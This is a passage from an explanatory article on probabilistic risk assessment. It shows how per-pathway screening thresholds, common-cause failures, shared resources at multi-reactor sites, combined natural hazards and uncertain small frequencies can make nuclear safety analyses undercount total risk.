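| More than 1,000 m | 3 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.88 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 to 1,000 m | 9 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 to 100 m | 4 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.71 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 to 10 m | 1 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.93 × 10⁻⁸ |
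| **Total** | **17** | | **6.59 × 10⁻⁸** |

The printed figures add up to 6.59 × 10⁻⁸ a year, but the paper gives a total of 6.15 × 10⁻⁸ without explaining the difference. Both totals are well above 10⁻⁸, the threshold Fiely and colleagues use for newer plants.

Of the 17 ranges, 16 are below the threshold of 10⁻⁸ a year. An analyst who screened them one at a time would keep only objects of 25 to 50 m and drop the other 16 ranges, which together contribute about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. This is three and a half times the threshold and more than the retained range contributes. It is only about a fifth of the 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ that 16 ranges at the threshold would contribute, because most of them are far below it.

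Fiely and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the sum with the threshold. The mistake would have been small at this plant anyway, because 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ is about 1.6 percent of the AP1000's total core damage frequency.

Mid-sized objects contribute so much because, as diameter falls, impact frequency rises faster than the damaged area shrinks. Under the power law, a tenfold drop in diameter makes impacts about 226 times more frequent. The damage radius falls from 340 km for objects 1,000 to 1,250 m across to 50 km for those 100 to 200 m across, so the damaged area shrinks by a factor of only 46.

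The smallest objects show how much the total can depend on where a list stops. The paper assumes a fixed damage radius of 1 km for everything under 25 m, so the contribution from these objects is proportional to the number of impacts. Extending the table from its 3 m cutoff down to 1 m under the same assumption would add about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, nearly twice the existing total. That figure would be absurd, because a one-metre rock can't wreck everything within a kilometre. But this is a physical reason for leaving out such small objects, and an analyst couldn't have worked out from the arithmetic alone that the table should stop at 3 m.

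### How splitting changes the answer

The division of meteorites into 17 ranges is the analyst's choice. With one, four or twenty ranges, the total would still be 6.59 × 10⁻⁸ a year, but the amount omitted under a threshold of 10⁻⁸ for each range would be very different.

| How the analyst divides the hazard | Omitted (per year) | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| One range | 0 | 0% |
| Four groups, as in the table above | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 27% |
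| The paper's 17 ranges | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 53% |
| Twenty ranges, with the largest of the 17 split into four equal parts | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |

In the last row, each quarter of the largest range has a frequency of about 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so every range passes the test and the whole hazard is screened out. As with the invented plant's valve error, splitting the hazard lowers the frequency of each part without lowering the total risk.

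A more detailed study usually distinguishes more scenarios, so it can omit more risk than a rough one, even if nobody is trying to hide a risk.

### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Many people ignore some risks in everyday life. For example, someone who drives to a shop for a missing ingredient probably doesn't weigh the chance of killing a pedestrian. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should include a threshold below which risks don't count.

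Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, illustrates the splitting problem with an example. You want to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and 1 in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of the affected houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000 for ignoring a risk, you may drill if you treat blue and brown asbestos as separate risks (1 in 20,000 each), but not if you treat them as a single risk (1 in 10,000).

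Using the most detailed description would not work, because we could distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact quantity and composition of the dust, including harmless plaster dust. Every one of them would be below the threshold, and Smith points out that the theory would then give no answer.

He also considers a threshold set relative to other outcomes instead of at a fixed number. Something then always remains above the threshold. But if the analyst divides everything into equally tiny pieces, none of them is small compared with the others, so none counts as negligible.

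Choosing a particular threshold doesn't solve the problem either. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions several proposals. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, suggested 1 in 10,000, reasoning that this was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and that reasonable people ignore it. A much more recent proposal is 1 in 2 quadrillion.

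Kosonen points out that a large risk of human extinction over a century becomes many tiny risks if you divide it by the hour in which the catastrophe occurs. For instance, a 1 in 6 risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 1 in 5 million per hour, far below Buffon's threshold. If you divided the century into periods shorter than about ten microseconds, the risk in each would fall below even the 1 in 2 quadrillion threshold. She calls it mad to ignore the overall risk for this reason, but finds it hard to see how a simple threshold avoids doing so.

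### The case against any threshold

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that thresholds of this kind should not be part of a theory of how people should choose. They first argue that no single threshold works in every case. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a seemingly negligible lifetime risk of death of 1 in a trillion per person would mean a hundred million expected deaths. A sensible threshold must therefore depend on how many people the risk affects.

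The size of an omitted risk also depends on who counts as the affected group. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a thousand towns of 5,000 people each decide separately whether to allow it. Each town faces about a 0.5 percent chance of a death. If every council ignores chances below 1 percent, they all approve the chemical without considering the risk. Across all the towns, however, the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent.

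Lundgren and Stefánsson assume that a near-certain death isn't negligible, so the threshold can't apply to each town separately. If it applies to the whole population over time instead, a regulator has to consider everyone the chemical might affect, now and later, along with other chemicals that might be introduced. They argue that no real decision-maker has enough information to do this. A threshold is attractive mainly because it saves effort, but applying it properly would take more effort than people can manage.

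They also have an objection that doesn't depend on adding risks together. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. A rule that completely ignores this risk rates the paints as equally good, although the safer paint is better for some children and worse for none. A similar rule in a reactor assessment could hide a pathway that engineers could remove at almost no cost. Using small risks as tie-breakers would solve the paint case, but Kosonen notes that this fails in more complicated cases.

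### Which reply works best

*On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Aven and Seif, 2022) defends the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". It uses ideas of risk that include uncertainty and the limits of knowledge as well as probability. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) quotes this defense and replies that the problem arises whether people apply the principle locally or globally. A rule can be useful in practice and still undercount total risk, as the meteorite example shows.

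Smith proposes instead that a risk is negligible if its occurrence would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would call for a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive would need one, such as failed brakes, but the draw of a particular lottery ticket would not, however unlikely it was. This solves the asbestos problem because "blue or brown" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so splitting the danger by color doesn't change whether it is negligible.

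But the same feature makes the theory unsuitable for calculating total risk, which is a serious drawback in a risk assessment. If each of a thousand pathways is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is the possibility that at least one of them occurs, even if that is likely. Almost every route to core damage also involves a failure that would need explaining. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to three other objections to the theory and outlines possible modifications.

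A better reply, which Pruss (2022) considers, is to ignore small possibilities only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. In the asbestos example, you could then ignore one colour but not both. The thousand towns could not all ignore the chemical if they counted their risks together. Splitting a pathway into smaller pieces would no longer make it easier to ignore, because the pieces have the same combined probability as the whole.

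Pruss objects that a threshold on total probability doesn't settle which possibilities to ignore. He imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from minus one up to some very large number. Every result is extremely unlikely, so a threshold on single results would discard them all, although the game is clearly worth playing. A threshold on the total would discard only some of them, but the value of the game would then depend on whether the small prizes or the large ones were discarded.

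This objection matters much less when every pathway leads to the same harm. In an assessment of core damage frequency, dropping one pathway of 10⁻⁷ a year removes the same amount from the total as dropping ten of 10⁻⁸ each, so analysts can drop whichever ones save the most work. The same is true of the two colours of asbestos.

When the harms differ in severity, analysts need a way to choose which outcomes to ignore. Kosonen describes one called tail discounting, which ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small share of the probability at each end. Splitting an outcome into several pathways doesn't change its place in the ranking, so it doesn't affect whether the outcome is ignored. Her main objection is that a person who follows the rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Safety analysts have a more immediate objection, because the rule would ignore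 the worst accidents first.

A regulator who limits the total omitted risk must still decide how widely to add, the question Lundgren and Stefánsson raise. If each of a hundred plants may omit pathways totaling 10⁻⁶ a year, omissions across the country may total about 10⁻⁴ a year, and other industries have omissions of their own. For reactors, the regulator can use the safety goal to decide, adding up the omissions at each plant if the goal is per plant, and multiplying by the number of plants if it is national. Lundgren and Stefánsson think a global threshold requires a complete view of the future, but these calculations need only a rough upper limit on the sum. Their objection is stronger for chemicals, where a regulator would have to set an upper limit on the risks of products that nobody has invented yet.

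## What changes when pathways share a cause or a resource?

The ceiling of N × t holds whether or not the pathways are linked, but only if the frequency of each pathway is right. A shared cause can make the true frequency far higher than the analyst's figure when several failures must happen together to cause harm. If any one of several pathways can cause harm on its own, a shared cause makes them tend to occur together, so adding their frequencies overstates the chance that at least one occurs.

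Suppose three identical tanks of toxic gas stand on one site. About once in 100,000 years, an earthquake strikes that has a 50% chance of breaking each tank. A leak from one tank would kill workers on the site, but the gas would reach a nearby town only if all three broke. The tanks might break independently, or they might share a weakness that makes them all break or all survive.

| Frequency per year | Tanks break independently | Tanks break together |
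|---|---|---|
| At least one tank breaks | 8.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All three break | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average number of broken tanks | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding the frequencies for the three tanks overestimates how often accidents endanger workers, because an earthquake that breaks all three tanks gets counted as three accidents. The sum is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is higher than the frequency of the earthquake that causes the accidents. The shared weakness makes the overcount worse.

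For the town, the analyst would multiply the three probabilities and get 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a quarter of the true figure if the tanks break together. With a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the analyst would wrongly screen out the danger to the town. The average number of broken tanks is the same in both columns, but the shared weakness concentrates the damage in fewer, worse accidents.

The overcount also occurs in real risk models. Ball's *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, part of an NRC study of a two-reactor plant, follows accidents past core damage and sorts them by type of radioactive release. The release category frequencies should add up to the core damage frequency, but the software can produce a higher total. Overlapping cut sets usually add little, but large failure probabilities can inflate the total significantly, especially for earthquakes, unless analysts correct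 for them.

### Why backups fail together

Sharing a fuel tank made the invented plant's generators more likely to fail together, but dependence can also make a joint failure less likely. Suppose each of two standby generators is out of service for planned maintenance 1 percent of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding both out of service, but a sensible crew would never schedule both at once. Risk software can delete such impossible combinations from the results, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018), a draft guide for oil and gas drilling.

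Analysts can include many dependencies between components directly in a fault tree. If several pumps use the same power supply, the tree shows loss of that supply as a cause of each pump's failure, as with the shared switchboard in the invented plant. The term "common-cause failure" covers failures from shared causes that the model does not show explicitly. Cross and Youngblood say that up to about 10 percent of component failure events involve several components failing from essentially the same cause. Their examples include subsea bolts that crack because they all have the wrong coating, and diesel generators that fail from the same poor maintenance.

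Each common-cause failure needs a root cause and what engineers call a coupling factor, something that exposes several components to that cause. If two identical electronic devices fail in a hot room, the root cause is their sensitivity to heat, and the coupling factors are their identical design and shared room. Analysts therefore look for components with the same design, location, staff or procedures. Redundancy tends to create coupling factors because backups are often copies of the equipment they back up. The same concern applies to two AI monitors built on the same model.

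### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is one of the oldest and simplest ways to account for common-cause failure. It divides a component's failures into those that happen independently and those that come from a shared cause. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each of two identical components has a total failure probability of q, the probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = [(1 − β)q]² + βq

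The squared term is the probability that both components fail independently. The other term, βq, is the probability that a shared cause disables both.

Suppose a starting event happens 0.01 times a year, and causes harm only if two barriers both fail. Each barrier fails with a probability of 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, the frequency of harm is:

0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1 × 10⁻⁸ a year

If 5 percent of failures are shared, it is:

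0.01 × [(0.95 × 10⁻³)² + 0.05 × 10⁻³] = 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year

With a threshold of 10⁻⁷ a year, an analyst who assumes independence would screen the pathway out, although its true frequency is five times the threshold. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared term, since the independent term contributes only about 9 × 10⁻⁹.

Analysts can estimate β from failure records:

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of single failures and n₂ is the number of events in which both components failed from a shared cause. The 2 appears because each shared event disables two components. In Cross and Youngblood's example, 100 single failures and three double failures yield 6/106, or 5.7 percent.

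Three events are a weak basis for a precise estimate, but a screening decision may not need one. The pathway above exceeds the threshold once β is just over 0.9 percent. Even one double failure alongside 100 single ones would give a β of 2 percent, which would be enough to keep the pathway in the assessment.

The model also shows why adding more copies of a barrier may not help much. Cross and Youngblood list generic values for the fraction of failures that disable every component in a group. For systems that need only one working component, if staff test the components at staggered times, the fraction is 5 percent with two components, 3 percent with three and 2 percent with four. If staff test them together, the fractions are 10, 8 and 7 percent. The table applies these values to the same starting event.

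| Number of identical barriers | Independent failures (per year) | Shared failures, staggered tests | Shared failures, simultaneous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

If failures were independent, each extra barrier would cut the risk a thousandfold. With the generic values, two extra barriers together cut it by less than a factor of three, and the pathway never drops below the threshold. Changing the design, location or maintenance crew of one barrier could reduce the risk more than adding another identical barrier.

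The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. This assumption works well for pairs, but less well when partial failures matter. Cross and Youngblood give the example of a drilling vessel with six thrusters, which could lose its position if all the forward or all the aft thrusters failed. Such a system needs a model that gives separate probabilities for different combinations of failures.

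### Ten starting events and the same two barriers

Suppose ten different starting events each happen 0.01 times a year, and the same two barriers protect against all of them. An analyst who assumes the barriers fail independently calculates a frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year for each pathway, screens out all ten, and estimates their combined frequency at 10⁻⁷ a year. If β is 5 percent, the combined frequency is 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, 51 times the analyst's estimate.

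The true remainder is also about five times the ceiling of N × t = 10 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ a year. The ceiling fails because all ten pathways are above the threshold, although the analyst thinks they are below it. A single wrong assumption about the barriers makes all ten figures too low, so the errors don't cancel when the analyst adds the figures.

Even with the right β, an analyst who screens the pathways one at a time can omit too much risk, as with the ten kinds of pipe break. If each starting event happened only 0.001 times a year, each pathway would be below the threshold at 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, but all ten together would be above it at 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. The analyst should instead group the starting events by the barriers they challenge.

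Shared barriers can also make the sum too high as an estimate of the chance of any harm. Suppose a barrier that fails stays broken for a whole year without anyone noticing. Both barriers are broken in about 5.1 out of every 100,000 years, and during such a year any of the ten starting events would cause harm. If each starting event happens 0.01 times a year, the chance that at least one occurs in such a year is 9.5 percent. The chance of harm in any year is therefore 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the sum of 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ is only about 5 percent too high.

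The difference is much larger if the starting events are common. If each happened once a year, the sum would be 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, but the chance of any harm in a given year would be only a tenth of that, because both barriers have to be broken first. The sum would still be the correct average number of harms per year, but each year with any harm would have about ten. An emergency service would need to prepare very differently for ten harms in one year than for ten spread over many years.

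### Errors by the same crew

Truncation can hide common-cause failures. Cross and Youngblood consider three pumps that circulate drilling fluid, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. If the pumps fail independently, the probability of losing all three is 10⁻¹². If 7 percent of each pump's failure probability comes from a shared cause that disables all three, the probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, seven million times higher. If the model includes only independent failures, the software may discard this combination as negligible, and the results won't show that the pumps could fail together.

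In their guide, analysts therefore add a common-cause event to the fault trees before they solve the model. They first give the event a simple, deliberately high value, then drop a group of components only if the group contributes little even with this value.

Human errors need the same treatment. Cross and Youngblood count shared staff and procedures as coupling factors. For example, a technician who misunderstands a repair may make the same mistake on every pump. Operators who misread an accident at the start may then miss several of the actions that would have stopped it.

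Suppose a starting event happens 0.01 times a year and causes harm only if the crew misses three separate actions, each with a probability of 0.01. If the errors were independent, the frequency of harm would be 10⁻⁸ a year. Suppose instead that a crew that misses the first action has a 50 percent chance of missing the second, and that a crew that misses both has a 50 percent chance of missing the third. The frequency is then:

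0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

This is 2,500 times higher. If the software first solves the model with independent errors and a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ a year, it discards the combination. An analyst who then corrects the remaining cut sets for dependence will not see it.

One solution is to start with very high error probabilities. If the analyst temporarily sets the probability of each of the three errors to 0.5, the combination has a frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻³ and stays above the cut-off. The analyst can then find every cut set with several errors, decide how closely the errors are linked, and enter realistic values. This takes more computing because the software must keep many combinations that later prove negligible.

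A severe accident can also link actions that seem unrelated. Ball lists ways a strong earthquake could affect operators throughout the plant. It might injure staff, damage their communications or block the way to emergency equipment, and supervisors might hesitate to send people into dangerous areas. Aftershocks could disrupt the work again. At Fukushima Dai-ichi, three large aftershocks came within about half an hour of the main earthquake.

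Ball nevertheless leaves most of the error probabilities for actions after core damage unchanged. These actions come many hours after the earthquake, and the original estimates already allow for the disruption from core damage, so further adjustment would be too speculative. Ball instead triples the error probabilities in a separate test, capping each at 1. For a pathway that needs two errors with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.03, tripling both raises the frequency ninefold. In the test, the chance of containment failure rose modestly, but water and sprays removed much less radioactive material from certain releases.

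Ball treats fires that force operators out of the main control room more strictly, assuming that all later operator actions in the model fail. These fires account for about 14 percent of the frequency of large early releases from fire. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since some actions could still succeed, but it does not make a pathway look negligible by multiplying small error probabilities as if they were independent.

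### Sites with several reactors

Reactors at one site can share a grid connection, emergency equipment and staff, and an earthquake or flood can strike all of them at once. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025), a draft report from the same study as Ball's, assesses the risk of the whole two-reactor site. The NRC reports that the frequency of accidents that damage both cores was about 10 percent of the total core damage frequency for a single reactor. Earthquakes contributed the most.

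The table below applies this percentage to two reactors that each have the median US core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for the plant in the study.

| Frequency per year | Independent reactors | With the 10 percent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both cores damaged in the same year | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At least one core damaged | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
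| Average number of damaged cores | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

At this site, ignoring shared causes is a far more serious error when estimating the frequency of a double accident than when estimating the chance of any accident. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the frequency of a double accident by a factor of 2,000. Adding the two reactors' frequencies would overstate the chance of any accident by only about 5 percent.

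According to an NRC analysis, a typical risk estimate for one reactor already includes every accident in which a shared starting event damages that reactor and others. Adding the estimates for two reactors therefore double-counts every such accident that damages both.

Adding up the health risks from separate reactors may also overstate the total, at least if each estimate correctly allows for what the reactors share. In informal calculations by NRC staff, doubling the amount of radioactive material released less than doubled the harm to health.

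Separate studies can easily undercount the risk to reactors that share equipment. Suppose a storm that happens 5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year cuts off power to two reactors, and the site has one portable generator, which can supply only one of them. The generator works 90 percent of the time. An analyst studying either reactor alone might assume that it would get the generator, and so estimate its core damage frequency from the storm at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The estimates for the two reactors are each below the usual US threshold of 10⁻⁶ a year, and they add up to 10⁻⁶.

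In reality, at least one reactor will go without power. If the generator works, one core is damaged, and if it fails, both are. The average number of damaged cores per storm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, which gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ damaged cores a year. The sum is too low by a factor of 5.5 because each study is based on the assumption that its own reactor can use the shared generator.

The IAEA's 2018 report *Consideration of External Hazards in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* restricts screening at sites with several reactors. Analysts can still drop a hazard because it is extremely rare, but they can drop one based on a rough, pessimistic estimate of core damage frequency only when they are assessing a single reactor. If the hazard could affect several reactors, they have to consider shared systems and how an accident at one reactor would affect the emergency response at another. The IAEA notes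 that nobody has developed simplified methods for this, so a hazard that isn't rare enough to drop needs a detailed study of the whole site.

Such studies are hard to complete. According to the NRC, the Level 3 project calculated core damage frequencies for all the multi-reactor starting events it identified. Computing limits restricted its analysis of radioactive releases and their effects on the public to two of those events.

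### Combined hazards

Natural hazards can coincide because one causes the other, as when an earthquake breaks a dam, or because they have a common source, as when a hurricane brings both high winds and a storm surge. They can also coincide by chance. Taekema and Brinkman (2019), in *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, count two hazards as a combination if the second arrives before the plant has recovered from the first. For independent hazards, the frequency of the combination is:

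F(A) × F(B) × T / 8,760

F(A) and F(B) are the yearly frequencies of the two hazards, T is the number of hours the plant needs to recover from hazard A, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. For dependent hazards, the formula is F(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability of B given A.

Suppose hazard A happens 10⁻³ times a year, hazard B happens 10⁻⁵ times a year, and a plant takes a week to recover from A. If the hazards are independent, B happens during a recovery from A about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a year. If they are dependent, the frequency could be as high as 10⁻⁵ a year, which would mean that B never happens without A. The second figure is about 50,000 times the first, so an analyst needs to know how the hazards are linked before dismissing the pair.

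Taekema and Brinkman also explain which previously dropped hazards analysts should reconsider. If analysts dropped a hazard because it rarely happens, it can stay out, since no combination that includes it can happen more often. But if they dropped it because the plant can withstand it, or because it rarely leads to core damage, combining it with another hazard might change the result. For example, a building may withstand a falling container, but not a falling container and an extreme wind at the same time.

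They tested the method on a research reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. They took the six hazards that had survived the original screening and restored two more, extreme rain and extreme snow. They assessed all 64 ordered pairs of these eight hazards, including repeats such as two fires. For independent pairs, they set a threshold of 10⁻⁹ a year and at first assumed that every coincidence would damage the core. Only nine pairs needed closer study, and they eventually screened out all 64. Even if every pair had been just below the threshold, the total would have been no more than 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Many pairs were screened out for reasons other than frequency, either because an existing analysis covered them or because the second hazard made the consequences no worse.

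The IAEA report gives a separate limit for correlated hazards, where one causes the other or both share a source. Analysts can leave out a combination if a pessimistic estimate of its core damage frequency is below 1 percent of the plant's core damage frequency from internal events. They can also ignore the plant's response and consider only how often the combination occurs. The limit is then 1 percent for a pessimistic estimate and 0.1 percent for a realistic one.

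For a plant with an internal-events figure of 10⁻⁵ a year, the limits are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, compared with the usual 10⁻⁶ for a single hazard. A stricter limit makes sense because a list of hazards contains many more pairs than single hazards, but the limit still applies to one combination at a time. If all 2,278 pairs on EPRI's list were correlated and each contributed just under 1 percent of the internal-events figure, their total would be about 23 times that figure.

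A study of the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary suggests that the real contribution can be much smaller. Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Combined External Events*, started with 666 pairs of hazards and used a frequency threshold of 10⁻⁷ a year. Only two combinations needed a calculated core damage frequency:

| Combination | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
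| Earthquake during extreme heat | 1.74 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Extreme wind and snow | 2.06 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Total** | **1.95 × 10⁻⁷** |

Single external hazards other than earthquakes contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year at Paks, so the two combinations add only about 1 percent to that figure. If all 666 pairs had been just below the threshold, they would have added up to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. However, the total of 1.95 × 10⁻⁷ covers only the combinations the team calculated. The team judged the others negligible or already covered by studies of single hazards, but did not report a sum for the negligible ones.

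The larger of the two contributions comes from hazards with no causal link. A moderate earthquake could disable the plant's ventilation and cooling, and in hot weather important equipment would then overheat. This could happen even if the plant could withstand either the earthquake or the heat alone. The estimate depends heavily on expert judgement about overheating, and changing the assumed temperatures by 1°C doubles or halves it. Siklossy and colleagues regard the estimate as an upper bound.

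Different hazards can disable a safety system and its backup, as in the combination of wind and snow. High wind cuts off outside power, and the snowstorm blocks the air intakes of the diesel generators that should replace it. The team had no plant data on blocked intakes, so they assumed a 10 percent chance of blockage in a heavy snowfall.

They also found that the plant's drains were a shared resource. When a storm cuts off outside power, the diesel generators discharge cooling water into the drains that also carry away the rain. The plant had recently added two pipelines, which gave the drainage system enough capacity for both, and the team judged the remaining risk negligible. An analyst who studied rain and power loss separately could easily have missed that both add water to the same drains.

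In Japan, *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard four-stage procedure. Analysts first remove unimportant hazards and combinations, mainly by judgement. They then estimate how often the remaining hazards coincide, pessimistically assuming that every coincidence damages the core. Next, they consider whether damage from one hazard would weaken equipment against the next hazard. Finally, they consider how the whole plant and its staff would respond.

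The proposal keeps some hazards that would be unimportant alone. For instance, a chemical spill on a nearby road might not threaten a reactor, but it could keep staff from reaching equipment after an earthquake. In Choi and colleagues' example, sorting 25 hazards into 16 groups reduces the number of possible pairs from 300 to 120. They also consider hazards that arrive while the plant is still damaged from an earlier one.

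One of the rules for screening out single hazards could omit a large risk. For hazards that are difficult to quantify, such as a direct meteorite impact, analysts can drop any whose frequency is below the plant's target core damage frequency. If a hazard just below that limit always damaged the core, it could account for nearly the whole target, and two such hazards could exceed it. Choi and colleagues have so far developed only the first stage of the procedure in detail, so it is too early to tell how much risk the full procedure would omit.

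## Can very small frequency estimates be trusted?

Even with a sound screening rule, an analyst can drop the wrong pathway, because the rule compares the threshold with an estimate that may be far from the true frequency. The probability distributions for these estimates can be very wide. In a Nuclear Energy Agency example of a small cooling water leak from a pressurised water reactor, the 5th percentile is 10⁻⁶ a year and the 95th is 10⁻³, a thousandfold range for a fairly ordinary plant fault. The range may be narrower for many external hazards.

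### Mean, median or upper bound

To compare a distribution with a threshold, the analyst has to reduce it to one number. That number could be the median (which the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below), the mean (the probability-weighted average), or an upper bound such as the 95th percentile. Few of the thresholds in the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey specify which to use, but the US standard calls for a mean. Finland's figures and Germany's earthquake figure, which define the events a plant's designers must allow for, are medians.

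The choice matters because distributions for rare events usually have a long upper tail. Analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is k times the median, then:

σ = ln(k) / 1.645

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

The mean is about 2.7 times the median for k = 10 (σ = 1.40) and about 8.5 times the median for k = 30. The table applies these ratios to a hazard with a median core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

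| 95th percentile ÷ median | Median (per year) | Mean (per year) | 95th percentile (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, an analyst who uses medians drops the hazard in every row, one who uses means keeps it in the last two rows, and one who uses 95th percentiles keeps it in every row.

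The mean is the right choice for total risk because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Medians don't add up this way. Ten hazards like the one in the middle row have medians that sum to 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but their expected total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) also states that the agency's safety goals are intended for comparison with means.

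The drawback is that the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, where there is the least evidence. Between the second and third rows of the table, the mean more than triples although the median stays the same. An analyst who is overconfident about the worst case will therefore get the mean wrong.

### Using one uncertain rate twice

Analysts rarely have enough data to estimate a failure rate for each valve or pump, so they pool the records of similar components and use the same estimate for all of them. Drouin and colleagues, drawing on a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, explain that this makes the estimates correlated. If the pooled rate is too low for one valve, it is too low for every valve that shares it. This differs from common-cause failure, in which the failures themselves are linked, because valves that share an estimate may still fail independently.

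Suppose two identical valves in series keep a reactor's high-pressure water out of weaker pipes, and the pipes burst only if both valves rupture in the same year. The analyst thinks each valve's yearly chance of rupture is either 0.0001 or 0.0009, with equal probability, so the mean is 0.0005. Multiplying the two means gives a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance that both rupture. But the valves are identical, so they have the same rate. The chance that both rupture is 10⁻⁸ if that rate is the low one and 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ if it is the high one. The average is 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 1.6 times the first answer.

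In general, if X is the uncertain failure probability:

E(X²) = [E(X)]² + Var(X)

The variance is positive whenever X is uncertain, so squaring the mean gives an answer that is too low. For a lognormal distribution, the correct answer is e^(σ²) times the square of the mean, or about 7 times if the 95th percentile is 10 times the median. With the same mean of 0.0005, this raises the estimated chance of a double rupture from 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. An analyst who squared the mean would wrongly screen the pathway out at a threshold of 10⁻⁶. For three identical components with the same uncertainty, the correct answer is about 360 times the cube of the mean.

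Drouin and colleagues use data from the 1981 paper to work through a milder case in which the true mean for two valves is 2.7 times the uncorrected mean. They warn that truncation can hide this error, as it can with common-cause failures.

The correlation usually has a small effect on the total for a whole plant. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that it added less than 10 percent to core damage frequency in several sample models. One reason is that common-cause failures often contribute more. If 5 percent of the valve ruptures came from a shared cause, those ruptures alone would give a double-rupture frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, about 14 times the corrected figure for independent ruptures. But EPRI lists coincident valve ruptures as a case where the correlation can be significant. Even if the average effect on the total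 is small, the frequency of a single pathway being screened may be wrong by a factor of seven.

### Four hundred years without a giant flare

The estimate for very large solar flares shows how little data a screening figure can rest on. Fiely and colleagues wanted the frequency of flares larger than any on record. They counted none in 400 years and used a standard Bayesian formula for the mean:

(number of events + 0.5) / years = 0.5 / 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year

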